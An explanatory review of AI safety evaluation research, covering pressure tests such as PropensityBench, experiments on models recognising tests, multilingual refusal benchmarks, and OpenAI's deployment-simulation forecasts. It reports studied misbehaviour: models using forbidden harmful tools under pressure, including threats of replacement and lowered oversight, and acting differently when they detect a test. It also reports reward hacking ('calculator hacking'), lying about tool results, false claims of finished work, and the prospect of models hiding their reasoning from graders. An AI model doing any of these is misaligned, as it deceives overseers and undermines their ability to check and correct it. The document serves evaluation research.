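The paper sets out in advance what would count against its position. For example, its concern would be moot if ranks on familiar and unfamiliar tasks correlated at 0.85 or more in at least two of the three conditions. Naming a threshold is good practice, but correlations between short tests can fall below 0.85 through noise alone, as they probably did in the competition. Researchers would first need to know how well two equivalent sets of tasks agree. Another requirement is that the new ranking changes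 the top ten, with an overlap below 0.85. Two top-ten lists that differ by one system share 9 of 11 distinct entries, or 0.82, so replacing a single system would meet this requirement.

Patel and colleagues are frank about what remains untested:

- They have not run the experiment that would test the proposal, or settled the weights in the formula.
- All their evidence comes from industrial maintenance, so the approach may not suit other fields.
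- They assume that their 12 groups of measurements are roughly independent, but have not checked.
- The 14 projects are implementation reports without peer review.
- They have no data connecting any ranking to results in use, such as how often human operators override the agent or how many incidents it prevents.

The last gap matters most here because a ranking could stay the same under every change of wording and equipment and still fail to predict incidents, if incidents depend on something that none of the tasks includes.

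### The missing direct comparison

No published study appears to have compared how well a composite alignment score and a single metric predict failures in deployed models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* excludes combined scores from its analysis. Petrova and Burden did not compare their general alignment factor, an obvious candidate for such a test, with outcomes after release.

The closest direct comparison is a study of text quality by Tian and colleagues, in which a composite of six dimensions did worse than the best single evaluator. A simpler combination, the median score of several automatic evaluators, did much better than the composite. Its Spearman correlation with the reference score was 0.801, almost as high as the best single evaluator's. Using the median also avoids having to know in advance which evaluator is best. Unlike the composite, however, the median combines several judgments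 of the same thing. Neither result concerns alignment or deployed systems.

Organisations choosing a model without outcome data can at least check whether a score responds to a known difference in safety. *When No Benchmark Exists* does this for SimpleAudit, a tool in which one model questions another and a third grades the conversation. The researchers compared ordinary models with versions they had altered to remove the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Depending on the set-up, a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model outscored one of the altered version 89% to 100% of the time. After about ten runs, a model's average score was stable to within roughly one point out of 100.

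The researchers state that this does not establish whether the score reflects safety in real use. Telling a normal model from one with its safeguards removed is also much easier than ranking two models prepared for release. When the researchers applied the tool to a real purchasing decision between Borealis and Gemma 3 in the Norwegian public sector, which model was safer depended on the category of scenario and the measure of risk. They therefore recommend against reducing the results to a single ranking.

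*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that the large amounts of data companies already collect about their AI systems do not make benchmarks unnecessary, because the data mostly measure other things. Clicks, response times, user retention and completed tasks show whether a system serves the company's goals, but not whether it helps users check its answers or who has to put things right when it makes a mistake. A confident false answer can even look like a success if the user accepts it and leaves satisfied. The paper concludes that usage data do not validate the claims developers base on benchmarks, and it proposes standard ways of evaluating deployed systems.

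Some studies examine failures in real use, but they cannot show whether multi-dimensional scores predict failures better than single metrics either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions, so a high score does not guarantee safe behaviour. To compare how well different scores predict failures, researchers would need several scores for each model and failure rates for many models, counted in the same way. Li and colleagues, who interviewed developers of safety benchmarks, argue for building benchmarks into deployment and for more open communication between universities and companies. Without such cooperation, outside researchers can usually obtain the scores but not the matching failure rates.

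## Experiments that change the conditions of a test

Comparisons between models are hard to interpret because models differ in capability, developer and training. An experimenter can avoid this problem by keeping the model fixed and changing the situation. If the same model behaves worse on the same tasks after someone adds a deadline, and the difference is too large to be chance, the deadline caused it. Such experiments show whether a score holds under conditions that might arise in deployment, but not how often those conditions occur.

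Most composite scores cover more behaviours, while these experiments measure one behaviour under more conditions. A developer who measures ten behaviours in calm, exam-like tests doesn't know whether any of the results would hold under pressure. Testing refusals under ten conditions helps answer that question for refusals, but it doesn't show whether the model makes up facts.

If a change in test conditions raises every model's failure rate but leaves their ranking the same, the original score still shows which model is safer. The score can be misleading if the change affects some models much more than others.

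### Pressure and tool names

*PropensityBench*, which Scale AI and several universities published in November 2025, gives an agent a task and two software tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The agent's instructions forbid using the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. Every call to the safe tool returns an error, and the agent learns that the cause is a fault in the underlying system. The agent can keep trying, give up or use the harmful tool, which only simulates its effects. The 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI copying itself or gathering resources without permission).

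The researchers then send up to twelve increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior people. Each series of messages applies one kind of pressure: time, money, scarce resources, offers of more power, threats to replace the agent, or a shrinking chance that anyone will notice a violation. The last kind is labelled "evaluation awareness", but it concerns oversight, not whether the model recognises a test. A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it uses the harmful tool at least once.

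| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure and a harmless tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

These scores cover models available in 2025, and buyers should not apply them to models released since. They still show that a test without pressure can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash looked equally safe without pressure, but under pressure Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the harmful tool more than six times as often as Claude Sonnet 4. The rank correlation between the two conditions, calculated from the published scores, is 0.64, with an interval from about 0.10 to 0.89. Gemini 2.0 Flash accounts for most of the change in ranking, and without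 it the correlation would be 0.87.

The conditions also differ in length. A run without pressure lasts at most 12 turns, while a run with pressure can last 156, and a single harmful call at any point counts. Suppose a model had a 4.7% chance of making such a call in every block of 12 turns, regardless of pressure. If the blocks were independent, it would make at least one in 46.5% of runs with 13 blocks. GPT-4o's actual scores were 4.7% without pressure and 46.1% with it. The same calculation gives 25% for o3, well above its actual score under pressure, and 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, well below its actual score.

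The blocks are unlikely to be independent, since a model that resists once in a scenario will probably resist again. This calculation may therefore understate the effect of pressure. Over 90% of GPT-4o's harmful calls also came immediately after a pressure message, but a neutral reminder to finish the task might have prompted some of them too. Runs of equal length with neutral messages would separate the effect of pressure from that of extra chances to make a harmful call.

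Changing a tool's name is a cleaner experiment, because the length of the run, the pressure and the warnings stay the same. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) gives the example of renaming "use_fake_data" as "use_synthetic_data". Such changes raised the average score by 17 percentage points and nearly quadrupled o4-mini's. The new names caused these increases, which suggests that the models relied partly on alarming words instead of the consequences described in their instructions.

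Yet the order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of names. A buyer could have used either set to rank the models, but o4-mini's failure rate differed between them by a factor of nearly four.

The researchers also asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool. On average, the models correctly said no in over 99% of scenarios. Nearly every model would therefore have had a perfect score for knowing the rules, so adding that score to a composite would have barely helped predict which models would break the rules under pressure.

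### Varying twelve conditions independently

A pressure message can combine a deadline, a threat and an order from a senior manager, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features of a scenario independently and at random, which let them estimate the causal effect of each one within these scenarios. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran 23 models in 11 simulated settings and collected over 600,000 samples. In one setting, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive should see, and one of the messages recommends shutting the assistant down.

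They measured effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so doubling the odds raises a failure rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%. The choice of scale affects which models look sensitive to a change. In *PropensityBench*, the score rose by 8 percentage points for o3 and by 42 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the odds rose by similar factors, 5.2 and 6.4. Most of the difference in percentage points comes from the two models' different starting scores.

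The largest effects came from four features:

- giving the AI a goal
- creating a conflict between the AI and people
- telling it not to act in ways that people would disapprove of
- telling it to act independently or to consult people

Three of these can be a sentence or two in the instructions. Companies that deploy a model often write these instructions themselves, so a safety score obtained with one set may not predict well how the same model behaves with another. Six of the 12 features were strategic, meaning they affected whether misbehaviour would serve the AI's goals. Together they explained behaviour about as well as the other six, which included the date and the amount of irrelevant text.

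Järviniemi and colleagues also describe how building such tests can produce misleading results. Their early scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour, so they had to modify them until some appeared. Suppose a researcher keeps adjusting a scenario that threatens to replace the AI until the AI misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. This could happen even if the threat had no effect, because the researcher selected a scenario that happened to produce a high rate, and almost any change would tend to lower it. The team reduced this risk by trying each modification on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. Even so, they use the rates to compare conditions, not to estimate how often misbehaviour occurs.

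### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a condition that experimenters usually don't intend to create. The evidence that models can recognise tests is much stronger than the evidence that doing so changes their behaviour.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared traditional tests with production traffic at OpenAI. GPT-5.2 wrote the responses in both, and separate copies of it then read the transcripts and classified each as a test or a real conversation. Other automated monitors searched the model's reasoning for signs of metagaming, the researchers' term for reasoning about being in a test or about how people oversee the model.

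| Measure | Alignment tests | Production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasoning considers the oversight process | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector did equally well on every other kind of traditional test in the comparison, including public, private, capability and alignment tests. It relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Its mistakes on real conversations mostly involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

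These figures measure only recognition of tests. The detector also had an advantage over a model in the middle of a task, because it read complete transcripts and was told to look for tests. Williams and colleagues had a monitor estimate how much awareness of being tested influenced the model's decisions, and the influence appeared greater in alignment tests. This estimate relies on interpreting the model's written reasoning, and nobody ran an experiment that changed what the model believed and measured the result. Deployment simulation, which has a model respond to real past conversations, brought all three rates to within 2.6 times those in production.

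### Whether recognition changes behaviour

To find out whether signs of a test cause a model to behave differently, researchers have to change those signs while keeping the request the same. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues did this in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and 35 open-weight models, whose parameters are public. They added a short framing to each request, and an LLM judge decided whether the model complied.

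| Framing of the request | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Original request | 18.0% |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% |
| "A grader will assess your response" | 13.2% |

Both framings made models more careful, and compliance was lowest when the situation was described as real. The researchers' control, harmless requests with identical wording, varied by only about 0.1 percentage points. If models were simply behaving well for the examiner, describing a situation as real should have made them less careful. Both framings may have made models more careful by suggesting that the response matters. This comparison does not support Nayan and colleagues' description of benchmark scores as an optimistic upper bound on how safely models behave in use.

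The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Describing the situation as hypothetical left average compliance almost unchanged but raised Qwen2 7B's compliance by 30 points. Of 140 combinations of model and framing, 21 showed a statistically significant change. When the researchers graded responses by keyword search instead of with an LLM judge, only one combination did.

A separate experiment tested one small DeepSeek model on 2,587 pairs of prompts. Calling a task hypothetical instead of real reduced outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%, but compliance rose only from 11.2% to 11.4% because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous responses. The model would therefore have looked less safe on a refusal benchmark but almost unchanged on a compliance benchmark.

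Changing a prompt's wording cannot isolate a model's awareness of being tested, because the wording may also affect how serious the request seems. Nayan and colleagues came closer by altering the internal signals that distinguish tests from real use, mainly in small Gemma models. This changed behaviour on three tasks, while random alterations did not. The result is causal evidence that those signals can influence behaviour, but the size of the effect may differ in the leading commercial models, which are far larger.

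The best model in the study scored 0.714 at distinguishing test transcripts from real ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect (people scored 0.819). On prompts that separated exam-like format from actual purpose, no model scored above 0.622, and several that had seemed good at recognising tests fell to about chance because they had mostly recognised the format. It may not matter to a buyer whether a model recognises a test or only its format, since a model that is more careful with anything resembling an exam gets an inflated score either way.

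*EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a benchmark that measures leading models' awareness of being tested. A developer could add an awareness score to a model's score profile, but could not use that score alone to work out how far to adjust the model's other results, because only one of 15 correlations between the various measures in Nayan and colleagues' study was significant. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) also argues against relying on a total, because different ways of thinking about a test affect behaviour differently.

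### New prompts, other languages and moderation filters

Deployed models also receive requests that differ from the benchmark's in ordinary ways. AIR-BENCH 2024, a set of harmful requests based on government and company policies, was entirely in English. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, Naphade and colleagues (2026) rewrote its prompts, added 21 kinds of risk from newer regulations and translated everything into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. They tested 14 models on both versions, scoring a refusal as 1, a partial or evasive response as 0.5 and full compliance as 0.

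On English prompts, the average score was 0.06 lower on the new set than on the old one. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and from fourth place to ninth, while Grok 4.3 fell only from 0.74 to 0.72. Among the 12 models without perfect scores, the old and new rankings correlate at 0.69. The new prompts are also more realistic, and half of them open with an appeal to authority, so the experiment does not establish whether scores fell because the old prompts had become too familiar.

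The effect of language was smaller on average. Scores across all four languages were 0.03 lower than in English, again excluding the two models with perfect scores. This understates the gap between English and the other three languages, because English prompts make up a quarter of the combined set. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the published figures imply a score of about 0.49 in the other three languages, compared with 0.65 in English. It scored slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro in English but about 0.10 below it in the other languages. Each English score is based on 670 prompts and has a standard error of up to about 0.02, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 between models could be due to chance.

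GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both versions and in every language only because moderation filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The scores are relevant to a customer who uses the same service with the same filters, but they do not show how either model would respond to a request that got through, or which model is safer. Naphade and colleagues did not measure how often the filters also block legitimate requests. A composite score would count both results as measurements of the models' behaviour, and an average of several such benchmarks could be high even if no prompt had reached the model.

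### When every component has the same distortion

The scoring rule can also distort results on several benchmarks at once. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran 26 small models on five widely used benchmark suites, counting harmful responses as 0, safe ones as 1 and ambiguous or irrelevant ones as 0.5. Many responses were ambiguous, and less fluent text was more likely to receive that label. When they changed how they counted ambiguous responses, the rankings shifted substantially, although the responses stayed the same.

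Suppose 60% of one model's responses are safe, 20% harmful and 20% ambiguous, while another's are 40% safe and 60% ambiguous. If ambiguous responses count as half safe, both models score 0.70. If they count as safe, the second model scores higher, 1.00 to 0.80, but if they count as harmful, it scores lower, 0.40 to 0.60. Averaging over several suites that use the same scoring rule would not stop the ranking from depending on that rule.

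A simple calculation shows how much a shared distortion limits a composite. Suppose each test score is the sum of three unrelated parts: the model's true tendency to behave well after release, with a variance of 1; a distortion common to all the tests, with a variance of d; and an error specific to that test, with a variance of e. The average of k tests then correlates with the true tendency at

r = 1 / √(1 + d + e/k)

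More tests shrink the last term but leave d untouched. The table assumes that e is 1.

| | One test | Average of five tests | Correlation between any two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared distortion (d = 0) | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Shared distortion (d = 1) | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With the distortion, no number of tests could raise the correlation above 0.71, which a single undistorted test already reaches. Results from the distorted tests are also more consistent with one another, because they reflect the same distortion as well as the same behaviour. A developer who judged composites by the consistency of their components would therefore prefer the distorted one, even though it is worse.

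A distortion reduces the correlation only if it varies between models. If exam-like formats improved every model's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, but forecasts of failure rates would be too low. The evidence from tool names is close to this pattern, since the rates changed a lot and the order changed little. The framing experiments are further from it, since the same sentence had very different effects on different models.

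A composite score can reduce distortions that its components don't share, so a developer gains more from varying the judges, formats and languages than from adding another behaviour tested in the same way. Measuring the same behaviour under two conditions also exposes a distortion that an average would hide. Exposing the effect of evaluation awareness, however, requires one condition that the model cannot distinguish from real use, and almost all the traditional tests in OpenAI's comparison were easy to recognise.

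## Forecasts checked against the behaviour of released models

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI built tests from real conversations so that the tests would look like real use. They forecast how often new models would misbehave, then counted how often the released models did. The same study found that a model could easily recognise traditional tests. It appears to come closer than any other published work to measuring whether tests before release predict failures after it.

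### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A deployment simulation has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
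4. The researchers write a description of each known misbehaviour for the grader, an LLM judge, and freeze these instructions. The grader then checks every reply. The share it flags is the forecast, which the researchers freeze too.
5. After release, they run the same grader on the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users adapt to a new model over several messages. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

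Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. The conversations covered the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. The data included no model earlier than GPT-5, so the team forecast only the other three releases. They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts in retrospect and the GPT-5.4 forecasts without having seen the outcomes.

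The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, sexual content or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern deception, such as invented facts, misreported tool results and false claims of finished work, though one covers statements in the model's reasoning that it is being tested. All are rare. On GPT-5.4, the most common was fabricated facts, at 322 per 100,000 replies, while harassment occurred 63 times.

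The sample leaves out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who do not let OpenAI train on their data. It also excludes companies that build the model into their own software and give it their own instructions, so the forecasts are less informative for those companies than for ordinary ChatGPT users.

### Scoring a forecast of a rare event

The easiest thing to check is direction, meaning whether a misbehaviour became more or less common, as forecast. A harder test is how close the forecast rate came to the observed one. When rates are this low, the plain difference between them is always tiny, so Williams and colleagues use a ratio:

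multiplicative error = the larger of forecast/observed and observed/forecast

The error is the larger of the forecast and observed rates divided by the smaller, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1. If the observed rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 both have an error of 2. A forecast of 1.7 against an observed 35.2 has an error of about 21. Because the ratio is undefined when a count is zero, the researchers add half a case to every count and one to every sample size.

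For formal tests they use the negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were true. For K cases in N replies and a forecast rate p, it is

loss = −(K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)) / N

Lower is better. For rare events, a forecast's loss exceeds that of a perfect forecast by approximately

excess loss = q ln(q/p) − q + p

where q is the observed rate. Common misbehaviours dominate this measure. The simulation forecast 127.2 cases of fabricated facts per 100,000 replies against an observed 322.3, an error of 2.5, and with rates in those units the excess loss is about 105. For extremism it forecast 1.3 against 4.6. That error is larger, at 3.5, but the excess loss is only about 2.5.

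The loss also penalizes overestimates more than underestimates by the same factor. A forecast of twice the true rate is penalized about 1.6 times as heavily as a forecast of half the true rate. A safety team would probably want underestimates penalized more.

### Predicting whether misbehaviour will rise or fall

The main rival to simulation was a set of tests that OpenAI already publishes, called Challenging Prompts. These are real conversations too, but OpenAI selected them because earlier models had responded badly. Comparing two models' results on them gives a forecast of direction. The tests exist for nine of the harmful-content categories, which allows 27 comparisons across the three releases:

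| Change in the production rate | Comparisons | Simulation right | Difficult prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

Simulation was clearly better on these figures for large changes, and it was also right about 84% of them across all 20 categories. Neither method did much better than chance on small changes, but this matters less because small changes are less likely to affect release decisions.

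Three of the difficult prompts' six mistakes on large changes were about extremism. No model in the series failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, while the production rate rose 18-fold, fell by more than half and then rose more than fivefold. Without extremism, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. The three extremism cases should still count, because a test that every model passes gives a buyer no warning. The production rates were very low, between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000, so the size of those changes is uncertain.

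### Predicting the rates themselves

The forecast and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across all 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases. OpenAI's own account of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times that.

A high correlation is easy to get, because some misbehaviours are over a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. Anyone who knows that fabricated facts are common and extremism is rare will get one. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. Both forecasts have a median error of about 1.5. The simulation forecast one misbehaviour, called calculator hacking, badly. Without that category, the simulation's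 correlation would be 0.95 and the other forecast's would be 0.88.

Williams and colleagues anticipated this problem and registered two formal comparisons for GPT-5.4. The first tested whether simulation would beat the previous model's rates across all 20 categories. Simulation had the lower loss in 11 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the result did not support the claim (p = 0.6567).

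Three categories determined that result. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies, and a positive number in the last column means the simulation did worse than GPT-5.2's rate.

| Category | GPT-5.2's rate | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4's observed rate | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
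| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| Other 17 categories together | | | | +5.4 |

The simulation predicted the new model's rate of lying about tools to within 5%, even though that rate had more than tripled since the previous model. No forecast based on the previous model could have done that. But the simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose. Without the fabricated-facts category, the average would favour simulation, though by much less than chance could produce.

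The simulation did better where rates changed most. Its forecast was closer than GPT-5.2's rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This split favours the simulation. Using GPT-5.2's rate as a forecast assumes no change, so its error is exactly the size of the change, and it is therefore least accurate in the categories that changed most. A developer also can't know before release which categories those will be.

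The second comparison was with the difficult prompts. Those tests don't give production rates, so the researchers fitted a line for each category relating past test results to past production rates, both on a logarithmic scale, and used it to forecast the rate for GPT-5.4. The simulation did better in six of nine categories (p = 0.0469). To calculate this p-value, the researchers took the nine differences in loss and tried all 512 combinations of plus and minus signs. In 24 of them, the average favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the actual average did.

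Forecasts based on the difficult prompts were far too low when a model did very well on them. GPT-5.4 made no mistakes on the prompts about non-violent crime, so the fitted line forecast 0.7 cases per 100,000. The observed rate was 11.4, about 16 times higher, while the simulation had forecast 12.0. On extremism, the line forecast 0.1 and the observed rate was 4.6. But this baseline was weak, since each line was fitted to only three earlier models. The prompts were also not designed for forecasting, and OpenAI warns in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, that error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

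### Forecasts that changed after the release

The p-values above belong to the final version of the analysis. Williams and colleagues publish all three versions:

| Version of the analysis | p, against the previous model's rates | p, against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March 2026, before release | 0.642 | 0.135 |
| Forecasts of 20 April, after release but before anyone saw the outcomes | 0.199 | 0.006 |
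| Final version, with errors corrected | 0.657 | 0.047 |

After GPT-5.4 came out, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts in April. No one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so these forecasts are a fair test of whether the improved method can predict production rates. But a developer deciding in March whether to release the model would have had only the March forecasts, which did not significantly beat either rival.

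The team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. One fixed a mistake in the difficult-prompt estimates, which made that rival stronger. Another changed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts from 74 to 267.7 per 100,000. The wrong figure had made the previous model's rates look like a much worse forecast than they were. Both corrections counted against the simulation, so there is no sign that the team was looking for a better result. The team still advises against treating the final comparison with difficult prompts as confirmatory, even though its p-value is below 0.05.

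OpenAI compares the simulation with the previous model's rates only for categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The Decoder's shorter account, *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, reports the 92% and 54% figures but not this comparison, so its readers could easily miss the weaker results.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking in which a model uses its web-browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. It first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic of these four models. When they retrospectively simulated GPT-5.1's release, the automated audit found calculator hacking.

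A search through realistic replies can find behaviours that nobody has thought of measuring, which a composite score cannot include. But the evidence is one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about when they ran the audit, and they call it limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

The same behaviour produced the study's worst forecast for GPT-5.4, 1.7 per 100,000 against an observed 35.2. If the simulation used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations in the study, that forecast rests on about three flagged replies, and the rate in the simulation could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.4 to 5 per 100,000. That whole range is far below 35.2, so sampling error can't explain the miss, and something about the simulation made the model behave differently.

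### Where the errors came from

To locate the problem, the researchers ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 wrote new replies in its own production conversations. A perfect simulation would match the production misbehaviour rates apart from noise, so any gap larger than noise must come from the artificial environment. The researchers also compared this simulation with the original one, which used GPT-5.2's conversations. Both used the same model and environment, so the difference between their rates shows the effect of using older conversations.

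The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without that source of error, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT users, which they have since fixed. The result is encouraging for the method because better engineering can make a simulation more faithful, whereas no developer can know what users will ask next month. But the two errors can cancel out, so removing one may make some forecasts worse.

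Misbehaviour rates in production also change while the model stays the same. Across the categories, the typical variation within a single model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Both users' behaviour and OpenAI's instructions to the models changed during these periods. The team sampled conversations from a long stretch of past traffic and now thinks the most recent ones might have predicted better. If a misbehaviour's rate varies by half from week to week, no safety score calculated before release can forecast it much more closely than that.

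### The same grader on both sides

The study counts a reply as misbehaviour if the grader flags it, both in the simulation and in production. This makes the comparison fair but hides the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags every reply that translates an offensive text, it will do so before and after the release, and the forecast will look accurate even though it is predicting the grader's mistakes. The example is realistic, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) attributes a drop in the model's score on difficult prompts about hate to requests to translate such texts, which OpenAI's policies allow.

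The grader is weak on fabricated facts, the category that most influences the comparison with GPT-5.2's rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes its judge for this category as having lower precision, meaning more of its flags are false alarms. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI also suspected that removing personal details from the conversations was producing false positives in this category. Part of the simulation's largest error may therefore come from mispredicting how often the grader raises false alarms.

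For the categories that involve deception, the grader reads the model's private reasoning as well as its reply. A fabricated fact, for example, counts only if the reasoning indicates the model knew it was false. This method works as long as models write down their intentions. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide what they intend, and either change would make a model seem less deceptive.

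OpenAI also owns the conversations, the models and the graders, and its employees wrote the study. Outsiders can't check the rates it uses as outcomes. No independent team appears to have replicated the study, and no other developer appears to have published a comparable one. Outsiders can run a cruder version with public conversations, but the researchers found its forecasts less accurate.

### Agents that use software tools

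Replaying a chat is simple because the model only has to write text. A coding agent reads files, runs programs and sends network requests, sometimes hundreds of times in one task, and its next step depends on the results. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage that the simulation is supposed to predict, so the researchers had a second language model simulate the tools by writing the output that each command would have produced.

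On its own, this second model was not convincing. The team gave it four aids:

- the record of the original task, so that it could return the same result for the same command
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually run commands
- a database of past commands and their results
- access to network services that allowed it to read but not to change anything

The first of these also lets the simulation reproduce failures from the original task, such as a brief service outage, which is useful because unexpected tool failures often provoke misbehaviour. It helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one.

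The team tested the method on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was given the real and simulated endings of a task and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases without any of the four aids and in 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo its own tasks, the rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in the real records.

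Neither result is a successful forecast of a new model. The judge's failure shows only that one language model could not tell the difference, and the team had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and that judge against each other. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports that a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, picked the simulated ending in only 42% of cases. The lower figure may mean that the newer judge was better at noticing flaws or that the new agent's behaviour was harder to simulate.

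### Failures too rare to appear

A simulation can miss failures that are too rare to occur in its sample. OpenAI puts the detection limit in these experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

The team also registered a prediction that no new kind of misalignment would occur in GPT-5.4's traffic above a rate of about 2.9 per 100,000. The threshold follows from the sample size. In 700,000 conversations, a misbehaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times, and there is only a 0.5% chance that it would appear fewer than ten times. The audit found nothing new. But this reasoning holds only if the audit detects every new misbehaviour that appears at least ten times, and the only evidence that it does is its success with calculator hacking.

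One remedy is to sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for this afterwards. If one conversation in 1,000 concerns weapons and a certain failure occurs only in those conversations, a developer could simulate them alone, estimate the failure's rate among them and divide by 1,000. This works only if the developer already knows which conversations are risky. A new model might also fail when using a tool that its predecessor didn't have, and no old conversation would include that tool. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend simulation as an addition to adversarial testing. Simulation shows how often ordinary users will meet a problem, while adversarial testing uses difficult prompts to find what a model may do in the worst cases.

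### Forecasts in later system cards

In a forum post about the study, Williams and colleagues wrote that safety evaluations "should be forecasts with post-release scorecards, not just obstacle courses". OpenAI's system cards for the models after GPT-5.4 contain several forecasts, but few checks of those forecasts against the models' behaviour after release.

The GPT-5.5 card of April 2026 contained forecasts from a method that OpenAI called "still experimental", with "sometimes significant biases". Three months later, OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.6 card that it could not fairly check those forecasts because it had changed the method too much. The forecast harassment rate fell from about 56 per 100,000 replies in the GPT-5.5 card to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the later card. But the later card lists no significant change in harassment between the two models, so most of the fall probably comes from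 a change in how OpenAI measures it.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI published these forecasts of change relative to GPT-5.5:

- 40% more disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies
- roughly 40% fewer harmful responses about mental health
- about 30% fewer false claims of completed work
- 10% fewer cases of concealed uncertainty
- no calculator hacking

OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it did not correct for testing many categories. With 20 categories, this could produce up to two false alarms on average. OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 redo its own conversations and found a median error of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misalignment. These figures measure how faithful the simulation is, not whether the forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol came true.

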